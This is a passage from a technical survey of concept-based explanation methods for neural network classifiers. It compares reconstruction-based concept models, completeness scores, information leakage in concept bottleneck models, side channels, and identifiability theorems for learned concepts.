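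They need this match because their explanations show what happens when a concept changes, and without it a change could produce something that never occurs in the data. Their example is telling a loan applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had made a negative number of late payments. They therefore model the data to produce realistic examples, and this reason would apply even if there were no other classifier to explain.

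They choose the total number of variables based on the complexity of the data, then choose how many become concepts based on the classifier. They first train with remainder variables only, adding more until the match with the data stops improving. Then they convert these into concepts one at a time, raising $\lambda$ each time so that the match does not get worse. They stop when converting another variable would no longer increase the concepts' influence on the classifier.

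For a network that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, the procedure gave one concept and seven remainder variables. Changing the concept turned a 3 into an 8, and changing the remainder variables altered features such as slant and thickness without affecting the label. For a network that sorts pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, it gave two concepts and four remainder variables. Replacing one of these concepts with a random value substantially reduced the classifier's accuracy, but replacing a remainder variable in the same way had a negligible effect.

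A simpler case in the same paper shows that, without remainder variables, covering the data can conflict with influencing the classifier. The data are points spread evenly around the centre of a plane, and the classifier accepts points towards the upper right. The model has two concepts, each a direction in the plane. When $\lambda$ is small, both point towards the upper right, where movement affects the classifier most, and together they describe the plane poorly. As $\lambda$ grows, they turn away from each other until they cover the plane better.

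O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also prove that this conflict disappears when the classifier has a single straight boundary and the model has one concept and enough remainder variables to cover all other directions. For any positive $\lambda$, the best concept is then perpendicular to the boundary, and the remainder variables capture the rest.

### Whether the concepts themselves cover the data

When a model has remainder variables, a good reconstruction shows that the concepts and the remainder together cover the data, but not that the concepts alone do. For example, the single concept for 3s and 8s does not distinguish a thin 3 from a thick one. That information is in the remainder variables, so the concept could not explain a classifier that responds to thickness.

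One could promote a remainder variable to a concept when a new classifier needs it, but people may not be able to use it. Suppose a model explains a classifier that separates squares from circles. The concept is shape, and one remainder variable has to supply everything else. That variable could be colour, or it could be "match", the harder-to-use alternative from the first section. Both allow perfect reconstruction without affecting the classifier's answer. In SurroCBM, by contrast, concepts that the mask blocks for one classifier remain available to the trees that explain the others.

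Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, use remainder variables in a classifier with built-in concepts. The decoder receives both kinds of variable, while the linear head receives only the concepts. Writing $z$ for the concepts and $r$ for the remainder, the main part of the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(x|z,r)+\log p(y|z)\big]-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(z,r|x)\,\|\,p(z,r|y)\big)$$

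The first term rewards reconstruction and the second rewards correct labels. The last term, weighted here by $\beta$, keeps the variables near a typical position for the image's class. Another term ties the concepts to human annotations. Marconato and colleagues consider this necessary because unsupervised learning cannot guarantee that concepts correspond to the properties that generated the data. In 2023, they named the number of annotations required as one of the method's two major drawbacks.

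The design allows for remainder variables, but the three main experiments had none. They used exactly as many variables as there were annotated properties, so the decoder had to reconstruct each image from the concepts alone. Two of the datasets consist of artificial or staged images that vary in a short list of known properties, so full coverage is at least conceivable. The third consists of photographs of celebrities, described by ten attributes such as hair colour, glasses and a smile. Many different people share the same ten attributes, so a decoder cannot recover a particular face from these alone.

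GlanceNets' concepts matched the annotated properties better than a concept bottleneck model's did in 13 of 15 comparisons, and accuracy was similar in 14. The bottleneck model had the same encoder and number of variables, but it lacked both the decoder and the term that keeps variables near a typical position for each class. GlanceNets' advantage therefore may not come from reconstruction.

A separate experiment included remainder variables to test whether they keep unrelated information out of the concepts. The researchers trained a model only on 4s and 5s, with one concept for each digit and eight remainder variables. They then used the two concepts to decide whether other digits were odd or even. This should have been impossible if the concepts meant only "4" and "5", but they scored about 30% on the paper's scale, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. A bottleneck model with no decoder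 or remainder variables scored about 28%. The remainder variables gave the decoder another source of information, but they evidently did not stop the concepts from carrying that information too.

A check that rejects unfamiliar images reduced the figure to about 2%. It rejects an image if the image's variables are far from those of every training class or if the reconstruction error is unusually high. In one illustration, a model trained on 4s and 5s rejects an 8 because the model cannot redraw it. The check rejected about 85% of the test digits. The decoder is useful here even without full coverage, because users can detect from its reconstruction error that the concepts do not suit an image.

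### Passing more than a score to the decoder

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* contains the most detailed measurements of reconstruction among these designs. Its model, LCBM, treats concepts as hidden causes of both the image $x$ and its label $y$. If the image adds nothing about the label once the concepts $c$ are given, the following is a lower bound on $\log p(x,y)$, which training maximises:

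$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x|c)]+\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(y|c)]-D_{KL}\big(q(c|x)\,\|\,p(c)\big)$$

The paper matches each term to one of the three requirements described in the previous section. The first term rewards reconstruction and represents "representativity". The second rewards predicting the label and represents "completeness". The third represents "alignment" with human concepts, though it uses no human judgement. It encourages each concept to be present in a chosen share of the images, for example 20%. LCBM applies this term to the average over a batch of images, because applying it to each image separately would push every concept towards a 20% probability in every image.

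In LCBM, each concept has an embedding of 128 numbers and a yes-or-no score that a user can read. The model sets the score by comparing the embedding with a learned prototype. The decoder receives the whole embedding if the score is 1 and zeros if it is 0. A concept such as "vehicle" can therefore pass on the vehicle's colour and size as well as its presence.

The researchers compared LCBM with SENN and the reconstruction version of BotCL on seven datasets. On the five with human concept labels, they also paired learned concepts with human ones and calculated an F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and falls with missed or false detections.

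| Dataset | Concepts | Error, BotCL | Error, SENN | Error, LCBM | F1, SENN | F1, LCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 10 | 1.40 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| MNIST, sum of two digits | 10 | 1.57 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.51 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 30 | 1.35 | 1.10 | 0.72 | – | – |
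| Skin lesions | 14 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Bird species (CUB200) | 112 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

LCBM had the lowest mean squared reconstruction error on six datasets and tied with SENN on the bird dataset. The table doesn't include a decoder that ignores the concepts, so it does not show what proportion of the variation each model covers. LCBM's accuracy was within two percentage points of an ordinary network's, or higher, on every dataset except the bird dataset, where it was about seven points lower.

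The researchers also estimated how much information the concepts carried about the image and the label during training. In LCBM, both kinds of information increased throughout. In most of the other models, information about the label increased while information about the image decreased, even in SENN and the reconstruction version of BotCL, whose losses reward keeping information about the image. This can happen because the reconstruction loss is only one term in the total loss, which can still fall if predictions improve enough to offset a worse reconstruction.

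People also found LCBM's concepts easier to understand than BotCL's. In a study, 72 participants each answered 18 questions, half about each model. They found the image that did not belong in a set, chose an image to complete a set, and named the concept a set represented. With LCBM's concepts, their accuracy was up to 25% higher on the first task and up to 64% higher on the second, and the names they gave on the third were more alike.

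Averaged over the five labelled datasets, F1 was 0.41 for the reconstruction version of BotCL, 0.51 for SENN and 0.68 for LCBM, and reconstruction improved in the same order. This could mean that better reconstruction leads to better concepts, but the models differ in many other ways, most importantly in what the decoder receives. SENN and BotCL give it one number per concept, whereas LCBM gives it 128 for each concept that is present.

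The readable scores alone cannot account for LCBM's reconstructions. Ten yes-or-no scores have only $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations, but MNIST has 60,000 training images, so many images must share the same scores. The proof in the previous section shows that such scores cannot support every possible classifier on those images. In the odd-or-even task, LCBM's ten concepts corresponded to the ten digits. A score could indicate that an image shows a 7, but the slant of the 7 would have to be in the embedding. If a later classifier depended on slant, an explanation based on the scores would miss this, however well the decoder redrew the digit.

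The embeddings thus serve much the same purpose as remainder variables, but LCBM's head uses them to set each concept's weight, whereas GlanceNets' head never receives the remainder. In tests, accuracy rose with embedding size and then levelled off. Restricting the decoder to the scores and measuring F1 again would show whether rebuilding the image improves the concepts that people read.

Comparing the two versions of BotCL comes closer to isolating the effect of reconstruction, because they share an architecture and differ mainly in the additional loss. The LCBM researchers tested both versions, calculating F1 and a concept alignment score, which also measures agreement with human labels (higher is better).

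| Dataset | F1, reconstruction | F1, contrastive | Alignment, reconstruction | Alignment, contrastive | Accuracy, reconstruction | Accuracy, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 88.1% | 98.0% |
| MNIST, sum of two digits | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 17.7% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 7.5% | 33.7% |
| Skin lesions | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 72.6% | 81.7% |
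| Bird species (CUB200) | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 20.1% | 51.1% |

Overall, the reconstruction version matched human labels no better than the contrastive version. Its average F1 was 0.41, compared with 0.43, and its alignment score was lower on all five datasets. If a reconstruction loss reliably led to concepts that people recognise, the reconstruction version should have had some advantage here.

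However, the reconstruction version was also much worse at its main task. On the birds it reached 20.1%, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported 69.3% for their own reconstruction version, which used 50 concepts instead of 112. A badly trained model may have poor concepts for reasons unrelated to its decoder. The comparison is therefore evidence against the idea that adding a reconstruction loss is enough to produce recognisable concepts, but it is weak evidence about concepts that actually allow the image to be rebuilt.

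## The case for keeping only what the prediction needs

Someone explaining a particular network has no use for details that a decoder must rebuild but the network ignores. If a network accepts squares and rejects circles, shape explains every decision, and a concept for colour only gives the user more to read. On this view, an explanation should contain only what the model uses, and a concept set should be judged by how well it accounts for that model's predictions.

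### The completeness score

Yeh and colleagues made this test quantitative. They split a trained network $f$ into $\Phi$, which computes an internal representation of the input, and the network's own head $h$, so that $f(x)=h(\Phi(x))$. Each concept is a direction in the space of representations. Its value for an image patch measures how closely the patch's representation points in that direction, with small values set to zero. Let $v(x)$ be all the concept values of an input $x$.

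A function $g$ then turns the concept values back into a representation, which the head processes as usual. If $y$ is the correct label and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness score is

$$\eta_f=\frac{\sup_g P\big[y=\arg\max_{y'}h_{y'}(g(v(x)))\big]-a_r}{P\big[y=\arg\max_{y'}f_{y'}(x)\big]-a_r}$$

The denominator is the margin by which the intact network beats guessing. The numerator is the same margin when the head receives only what the best possible $g$ can supply from the concepts. A score of 1 means the concepts preserve all of the network's accuracy, and a score of 0 means predicting from them is no better than guessing.

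The function $g$ resembles a decoder, but its output can differ greatly from the original representation as long as the head still gives the right label. Completeness can therefore rank concepts differently than coverage does. Colour covers far more of the variation in the four drawings than shape does, but for a network that accepts squares, shape has completeness 1 and colour has completeness 0.

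Because the score compares accuracies, a value of 1 does not guarantee that the concepts reproduce every decision. The network and its concept-based version could each misclassify 10% of images but get different images wrong.

Some concepts are complete only in combination. For example, suppose a network accepts only red squares and blue circles. Given just the shape or just the colour, the head is right half the time, so each concept scores 0 alone, but together they score 1. Yeh and colleagues give a more general example, a network that checks whether an odd number of independent yes-or-no concepts are present. Leaving out any one concept reduces the score from 1 to 0, however many remain.

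### Learning complete concepts and sharing the credit

To discover concepts, Yeh and colleagues freeze the network and adjust only the concept directions and $g$, a small network with 500 hidden units. They maximise

$$\log P\big[h_y(g(v(x)))\big]+\lambda_1 A-\lambda_2 B$$

The first term rewards correct predictions. $A$ is the average similarity between each concept and the patches closest to it, which encourages those patches to look alike. $B$ is the average similarity between different concepts, and subtracting it keeps them distinct. No term rewards rebuilding the image or the representation.

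They then divide the score among the concepts using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff between players. For $m$ concepts, the share of concept $i$ is

$$s_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\big[\eta(S\cup\{i\})-\eta(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of the other concepts. This is the average increase in completeness from adding the concept, taken over every order in which one could add them. For the network that accepts red squares and blue circles, whichever concept comes first adds nothing and the other adds 1, so shape and colour each receive one half.

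In one experiment, Yeh and colleagues used artificial images containing up to 15 different shapes, with labels that depended on only five of them. Participants looked at the patches closest to each of five discovered concepts and named the shape they had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes with Yeh and colleagues' method, but an average of 3.9 with principal component analysis, which picks the directions that reconstruct the representations with the least squared error. The result favours completeness over reconstruction as a way to find relevant concepts, but only eight people judged each method. Yeh and colleagues' method also has a term that encourages coherent patches, which principal component analysis lacks, so the completeness term may not explain the whole difference.

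In a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts achieved a completeness of 0.97, which means they accounted for almost all of the network's accuracy, though they were far too few to reconstruct a review. Two of them picked out negative phrases and the other two mostly positive ones. The network's average score on the test reviews fell from 0.516 to 0.103 when the researchers added phrases typical of the most negative concept, and rose to 0.678 when they instead added phrases typical of the most positive one.

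Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found that the score can fail badly in practice. They compared a perfect explanation, whose concepts and their importance came directly from the weights of a network's last layer, with an explanation made of random concepts. After training $g$ as Yeh and colleagues do, they recovered the network's chosen label for 9.0% of images using the perfect explanation and 97.6% using the random one. The definition assumes the best possible $g$, and a good one should exist for the perfect explanation, so training evidently did not find it.

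Kumar and Ahuja also object that $g$, with about a million learned weights, performs computation that the user of the explanation never sees. Their alternative needs no training. It multiplies each concept value by its importance and adds the results. By this stricter measure, none of the seven discovery methods they tested reproduced a network's outputs closely. They still do not want to return to reconstruction, and point out that a prediction may need only some of the concepts needed to rebuild the representation.

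### Leakage

Many researchers who work on concept bottleneck models argue that surplus information is harmful as well as unnecessary. They worry about leakage, which occurs when a concept's value carries information beyond the property in its name.

Suppose a bottleneck model must accept only red squares, but shape is its only concept. The concept map could give red squares a value of 0.9, blue squares 0.7 and circles 0.1. Anyone who rounds these values sees a perfect shape detector. But the head can accept every drawing with a value above 0.8 and make no mistakes, because the "shape" value also records colour. If the model mistakes a blue square for a circle and a user corrects the value to 1, the head then accepts the drawing as if it were red.

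*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage through mutual information. A learned concept leaks information about the task if its value provides more information about the label than the true concept does. In the example, the true shape provides 0.31 bits of information about the label, while the learned value provides 0.81 bits, the label's full entropy. Leakage about another concept is defined the same way, with that concept in place of the label.

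Parisini and colleagues describe how this could mislead a doctor. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts describes this, so training may encode that information in the concept values. A doctor who corrects the tumour's grade could then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. They list an incomplete set of concepts among the main causes of leakage, along with weak concept supervision, a badly chosen head and concept representations with too much capacity.

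### Penalising everything but the concept

Standard bottleneck training does not prevent this, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. It requires the internal value $z_j$ to predict concept $c_j$ but does not restrict what else $z_j$ contains, so $z_j$ could encode the whole image and still meet the requirement. Almudévar and colleagues want each value to be minimal as well as sufficient, so that it contains all the information about its concept and no other information about the input.

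Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a prediction in the opposite direction, from the concept's label to the internal value. The extra loss is

$$D_{KL}\big(p(z_j|x)\,\|\,q(z_j|c_j)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of $z_j$ that the encoder computes from the whole image, and $q$ is the distribution predicted from the label alone. If two images have the same label but different values of $z_j$, $q$ cannot match both, so the loss penalises the difference. For a yes-or-no concept, the researchers centre $q$ on 3 when the concept is present and on −3 when it is absent. Both distributions are Gaussians with variance 1, so the loss is half the squared distance between the encoder's output and the centre of $q$. The variance adds noise to each value, and without noise a later layer could read information from arbitrarily small differences.

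The full objective adds this penalty, with weight $\gamma$, to the task loss and the usual concept loss. To test it, Almudévar and colleagues left some image properties out of the concept set and measured how much of the uncertainty about them the internal values removed, beyond what the concept labels already revealed. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck model with a minimal one at the highest $\gamma$, for the withheld properties that the researchers treated as relevant to the task.

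| Dataset | Withheld information, ordinary | Withheld information, minimal | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Bird species (CUB200) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In MPI3D and Shapes3D, a few known factors generate every image, and the chosen concepts predict the label poorly. The ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy on these datasets must therefore come mostly from leakage. A user would have seen a list of sensible concepts that had little to do with the model's answers. Almudévar and colleagues do not regard the minimal model's lower accuracy as a defect, because it shows how little the concepts can explain.

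The penalty achieved less on photographs, removing hardly any of the withheld information in CIFAR-10 even at its highest weight. The measure can also miss leakage. With a low $\gamma$, the minimal model removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the withheld properties in Shapes3D, yet its accuracy was 100%. The concepts alone support an accuracy of about 30%, so the values must still have carried a lot of information about the label.

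The penalty made corrections more reliable. The ordinary model sometimes made more errors as the researchers corrected more of its predicted concepts to their true values. Minimal models with a low or medium $\gamma$ generally benefited most from corrections.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, apply a broader penalty. They maximise

$$I(Z;C)+I(C;Y)-\beta I(X;C)$$

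where $X$ is the input, $Z$ the network's internal representation, $C$ the concept layer and $Y$ the label. The last term penalises all information the concepts carry about the input, and the other two keep the concepts tied to the representation and useful for the task.

Unlike Almudévar and colleagues, they mostly found that accuracy improved with the penalty. A standard jointly trained bottleneck model rose from 70.8% to 72.7% on the bird photographs and from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on aPY, a more varied collection. Results on the animal photographs were mixed, and several models became slightly worse. A leakage score for the bird model fell from 4.69 to 2.00. When the researchers removed the most useful half of the concepts, leakage rose to 16.29 without the penalty and 13.23 with it, so the penalty reduced but did not eliminate the effect of an incomplete concept set.

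Differences between the concept sets probably explain much of the disagreement about accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues deliberately withheld useful properties, so a strict bottleneck had to lose accuracy. Galliamov and colleagues removed concepts only to test leakage. Their measurements also raise doubts about why the penalty helped, because some ordinary bottleneck models retained less information about the input than the penalised versions, and experiments with different values of $\beta$ were inconclusive. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that ordinary models discard useful information along with the noise. If so, which information a model keeps matters more than the amount.

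### Where minimality and reconstruction conflict

A minimality penalty discourages a model from keeping information that the named concepts leave out, whereas a reconstruction loss encourages it. Suppose shape is the only concept for the four drawings, with a value of 3 for squares and −3 for circles. Almudévar and colleagues' penalty is then zero, but the decoder cannot distinguish red from blue, so the reconstruction error is about 446.

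Suppose the concept map raises the value by a small amount $d$ for red drawings and lowers it by $d$ for blue ones. Despite the noise, the decoder can then guess the colour slightly better, which reduces the error by about $446d^2$. The shift also adds $d^2/2$ to the penalty. If the total loss counts half the squared error, as the variational bound does with $\sigma^2=1$, the shift lowers the loss whenever $\gamma$ is below about 446. Training then puts colour into the shape concept, which is leakage. With a higher $\gamma$, the shape concept carries no colour information, so the decoder cannot reproduce the drawings' colour.

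Adding a concept for colour resolves the conflict, because clean values then allow an almost perfect reconstruction. This is harder for photographs, because nobody can list and label every property that affects their pixels. Even with a complete list, Galliamov and colleagues' penalty conflicts with reconstruction, because the penalty applies to all information about the input, including information that belongs in the concepts.

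### Sending the missing information by another route

A model can also keep its concepts clean and pass the missing information to the head through a side channel or residual. Unlike the remainder variables in GlanceNets, which reach only the decoder, a side channel reaches the head and can therefore change the prediction.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that models often need such information, whether it comes through a side channel or through the concept values themselves. Concept labels are expensive, and it is hard to predict which concepts future tasks will require, so most real concept sets are incomplete, and a strict bottleneck then reduces accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and proposes training models to predict well when all their concepts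 have been corrected. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) also allows that well-controlled leakage about the task can be useful, but holds that leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

The extra route can make a prediction impossible to explain from the concepts alone. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how often this happens by running a model twice on each input, once normally and once with the side channel replaced by something that does not depend on the input. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the proportion of inputs for which the prediction stays the same. A score of 60% means that the side channel changes the prediction for 40% of inputs, so the concepts alone cannot explain those predictions.

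Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on photographs of celebrities and on a task that adds two handwritten digits. Scores on the addition task were low even when the concepts identified both digits and the head was flexible enough to add them. The side channel was unnecessary there, but nothing in training discouraged its use. Debot and Marra therefore added a penalty for differences between the two runs. In a linear head that judged whether a celebrity looked young, most of the weight then moved from the side channel to concepts such as grey hair. The best models reached 84.75% accuracy with the penalty and 84.94% without it.

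The penalty cannot make up for a head that is too simple. A linear head cannot pick out exactly the red squares and blue circles using shape and colour, even though those two concepts contain all the necessary information. A side channel can supply "red square" and "blue circle" as features, but the user then cannot see how shape and colour were combined. For this reason, linear heads in the addition task were either accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both.

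Corrections pose another problem. If a user corrects a concept while the side channel stays the same, the head may receive contradictory information. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by modelling concepts and residual variables as a joint Gaussian distribution, which records how they vary together. When a user replaces the concept values $z_c$ with corrected values $z_c^{*}$, the mean of the residual variables changes from $\mu_r$ to

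$$\mu_r+\Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}(z_c^{*}-\mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean of the concept values, $\Sigma_{cc}$ their covariance and $\Sigma_{rc}$ the covariance between residuals and concepts. A residual variable that usually rises with a concept thus rises when the user raises that concept, and one that is unrelated to it stays where it was.

The residual greatly improved accuracy when the model had few concepts. With only nine of the 85 animal concepts, the new model classified 91.8% of images correctly, compared with 68.4% for the corresponding model without a residual and 92.5% for an ordinary network. A linear classifier given the true values of the nine concepts reached only 76.2%, so much of the new model's accuracy comes from information that the concepts do not contain and that nobody has interpreted.

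How far users can still control such a model depends on how it is trained. Marcou and colleagues add a loss that penalizes wrong predictions made after all the concepts have been corrected, much as Espinosa Zarlenga proposes. They tested it on bird photographs, using 22 of the usual 112 concepts. Without this loss, correcting concepts improved accuracy when the model had 20 residual variables but had almost no effect when it had 500. Adding the loss made corrections about equally effective in both cases.

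### Completeness depends on the classifier

Supporters of input recovery can accept most of this and still object that completeness is measured for a concept set and a classifier together. The $f$ in $\eta_f$ is one network, and a perfect score for it doesn't guarantee a high score for another. Yeh and colleagues note that one can also calculate the score for a dataset without a network, but it still depends on one set of labels. They did not test their concepts on a second classifier, and their four film-review concepts would probably be of little use for explaining a network that sorts the same reviews by genre.

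Minimality can make the problem worse. Almudévar and colleagues also withheld some properties that were irrelevant to the task, such as orientation in Shapes3D. The ordinary bottleneck model's internal values still removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, whereas the minimal model's removed none, even at the lowest $\gamma$. This is an improvement for the original task, but if a later classifier depends on orientation, no head could recover it from the minimal model's concepts. Side channels do not solve this, because training fills them with whatever helps the current task.

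Like Pan and colleagues, Espinosa Zarlenga starts from uncertainty about future tasks, but accepts that part of each prediction will be unexplained because it depends on information outside the concepts.

The case against leakage still allows Pan and colleagues' alternative of putting that information into the concepts beforehand. A concept set can contain surplus information in two ways. A single concept may carry more than its name suggests, as when "shape" also records colour, or the set may include a separate concept that the current classifier does not use. Only the first makes corrections unpredictable. SurroCBM's mask can hide an unused concept until a later classifier needs it, but this works only if training puts shape and colour into separate concepts, and a low reconstruction error does not ensure that.

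## The case that reconstruction does not determine the concepts

Even a perfect decoder does not determine which concepts a method has learned. The pair "shape" and "match" showed this for yes-or-no concepts. For concepts that vary continuously, infinitely many alternative concepts also allow perfect decoding.

Suppose each drawing shows a grey circle, and only its size and brightness vary. Let $z_1$ be the size and $z_2$ the brightness, on scales where each follows a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and let the two be independent. One concept map returns $z_1$ and $z_2$, and its decoder redraws every circle exactly. A second concept map rotates these values by 45 degrees:

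$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

Its decoder first undoes the rotation, using $z_1=(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$ and $z_2=(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$, and then draws the circle as before. The reconstruction error is still zero. The new concepts also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of $z_2$ and $z_1$, which is zero, so they are independent because they are jointly Gaussian. The data, prior, reconstruction and total correlation are therefore the same for both concept maps. The variational bound is also the same if the encoder adds equal noise to both concepts.

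But the two pairs give different explanations. Raising $u_1$ by 1 while keeping $u_2$ constant makes the circle both larger and brighter, by about 0.71 standard deviations each. Suppose a classifier accepts circles of above-average size. Its rule is $z_1>0$ in the original concepts but $u_1>u_2$ in the rotated ones, which involves both concepts, and a head that receives only $u_1$ can match the classifier on at most 75% of circles. Coverage is the same, since any classifier can be written in terms of either pair, but a user of the rotated pair would not learn that the classifier responds to size alone.

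Neither pair is simpler for every classifier. If a classifier accepts circles whose size and brightness add up to more than zero, its rule depends only on $u_1$. Any other angle of rotation would give another pair that reconstructs the data perfectly.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, in general, the problem also affects distributions that, unlike Gaussians, do not look the same from every angle. In a disentangled representation, a change in a single underlying property changes a single learned value. "Unsupervised" means that the method learns from the inputs alone, without labels.

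The theorem applies to two or more independent continuous concepts, with joint density $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. It shows that for infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$, $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, even though almost everywhere each entry of $f(z)$ depends on every entry of $z$.

One can build such a function, $f$, from the rotation. It replaces each concept value with its percentile, converts the percentiles into Gaussian values, rotates these so that they all mix, and then reverses the first two steps. The mixed concepts have the same distribution as the original ones. A decoder that first undoes $f$ produces the same images from the mixed concepts as the original decoder produces from the separate ones. The two models therefore give the same distribution of images, so a method that uses only images cannot determine which model generated the data. Unlimited data would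 not help, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out.

The theorem requires the concepts to be independent, but this condition may not matter much. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an expanded version of the paper, Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent concepts. A more important limit is that the theorem concerns arbitrary ways of generating data, but real images may have a structure that favours one set of concepts. A method can succeed if its assumptions match that structure. Locatello and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers need assumptions about both the model and the data, and should state them.

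The researchers trained more than 12,000 models to test existing methods in practice, combining six variants of the variational autoencoder with six penalty strengths, seven datasets and 50 random starting points. The starting point and penalty strength seemed to affect disentanglement more than the choice of method. The researchers also found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels for the true properties.

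Two of the six methods penalise total correlation, as SurroCBM does. Stronger penalties generally made the noisy values that the encoder samples less correlated. But the encoder's average outputs, which researchers usually take as the representation, generally became more correlated. The theorem does not apply directly to SurroCBM, which is not fully unsupervised because it also learns from the classifiers' predictions. But those predictions provide no training signal for separating properties that none of the training classifiers uses.

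Locatello and colleagues also found no evidence that more disentangled models needed fewer examples to learn later tasks. This fits the circle example, where the rotation makes an explanation harder to read but removes no information that a head could use.

### Assumptions that rule out the alternatives

Squires and Ravikumar give a general test for whether a set of assumptions is strong enough to determine the concepts. They treat the features in a network's internal representation as generated by hidden concepts. A model consists of a distribution $Q$ over concept values and a mixing process $K$ that turns those values into features. The researcher's assumptions specify which distributions ($\mathcal Q$) and mixing processes ($\mathcal K$) are allowed.

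Suppose two allowed models produce the same distribution of features. Under the theorem's technical conditions, some one-to-one function $\tau$ then converts the concepts of the first model into those of the second, and it must pass two tests:

- Applying $\tau$ to the first model's concepts must give a distribution that is still in $\mathcal Q$. The set $\mathcal T_Q(\mathcal Q)$ contains the functions that pass.
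- Some mixing process in $\mathcal K$ must produce the original features from the converted concepts. The set $\mathcal T_K(\mathcal K)$ contains the functions that pass.

Let $G$ be the group of changes that count as harmless. The concepts are unique up to these changes if

$$\mathcal T_Q(\mathcal Q)\cap\mathcal T_K(\mathcal K)\subseteq G.$$

In the circle example, the rotation passes both tests. If the only assumptions are that the concepts are independent and the mixing is one-to-one, many other functions pass too. Requiring linear mixing, in which each feature is a weighted sum of the concepts, leaves only linear functions. If all concepts have variance 1, only rotations and reflections survive. Squires and Ravikumar then add the classical assumption that at most one concept is Gaussian, which removes everything except a change of order. (Flipping a concept's sign also passes both tests,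 though their statement omits it.)

The values of two independent, uniformly distributed concepts fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, and the new concepts are not independent, because when one is at its maximum the other must be zero. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues also covers uniform distributions, but there the function that mixes the concepts is nonlinear. Uniqueness thus depends on restricting both the distribution and the decoder.

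Sparsity can replace independence. Suppose the mixing is linear and each input has at most three active concepts, though there may be more concepts than features overall. If every set of six concept directions in feature space is linearly independent, the concepts are unique up to order and scale. The condition involves six directions because if two different combinations of up to three concepts gave the same features, their difference would be a combination of up to six directions that equals zero. Sparse autoencoders do not normally enforce this condition.

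The theorem does not require the concepts to recover the input, or even the features. In the linear cases above, they recover the features exactly, but the theorem also allows noise. Suppose a yes-or-no concept determines which of two overlapping bell curves a feature value comes from. With unlimited data, one can work out both curves and how common each is, so the concept is unique apart from which value is called "yes". But one cannot rebuild the feature value from the concept, or always tell from the value which curve it came from. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) develops a related framework for data with known attributes, and uses the same constraints to analyse attributes that were absent from training.

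### Concepts inside a trained network

Leemann and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain trained networks. They assume that a list of components $z$ generates each image and that the network's embedding is $e=Dz$, where $D$ is an unknown invertible matrix. They want a matrix $M$ for which $Me$ equals $z$ up to order and scale. If the components are independent and at most one is Gaussian, independent component analysis finds $M$ by looking for directions whose values are independent. Principal component analysis can work with components that are merely uncorrelated, but it also requires them to have unequal variances and lie at right angles in the embedding, which Leemann and colleagues consider unlikely.

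Real properties are often correlated. In one example, a standard image classifier mistakes a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. The concept "darkness" explains the error, since most photographs of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. But this correlation violates the independence assumption, and a method that merged darkness with other properties could hide the cause of the error.

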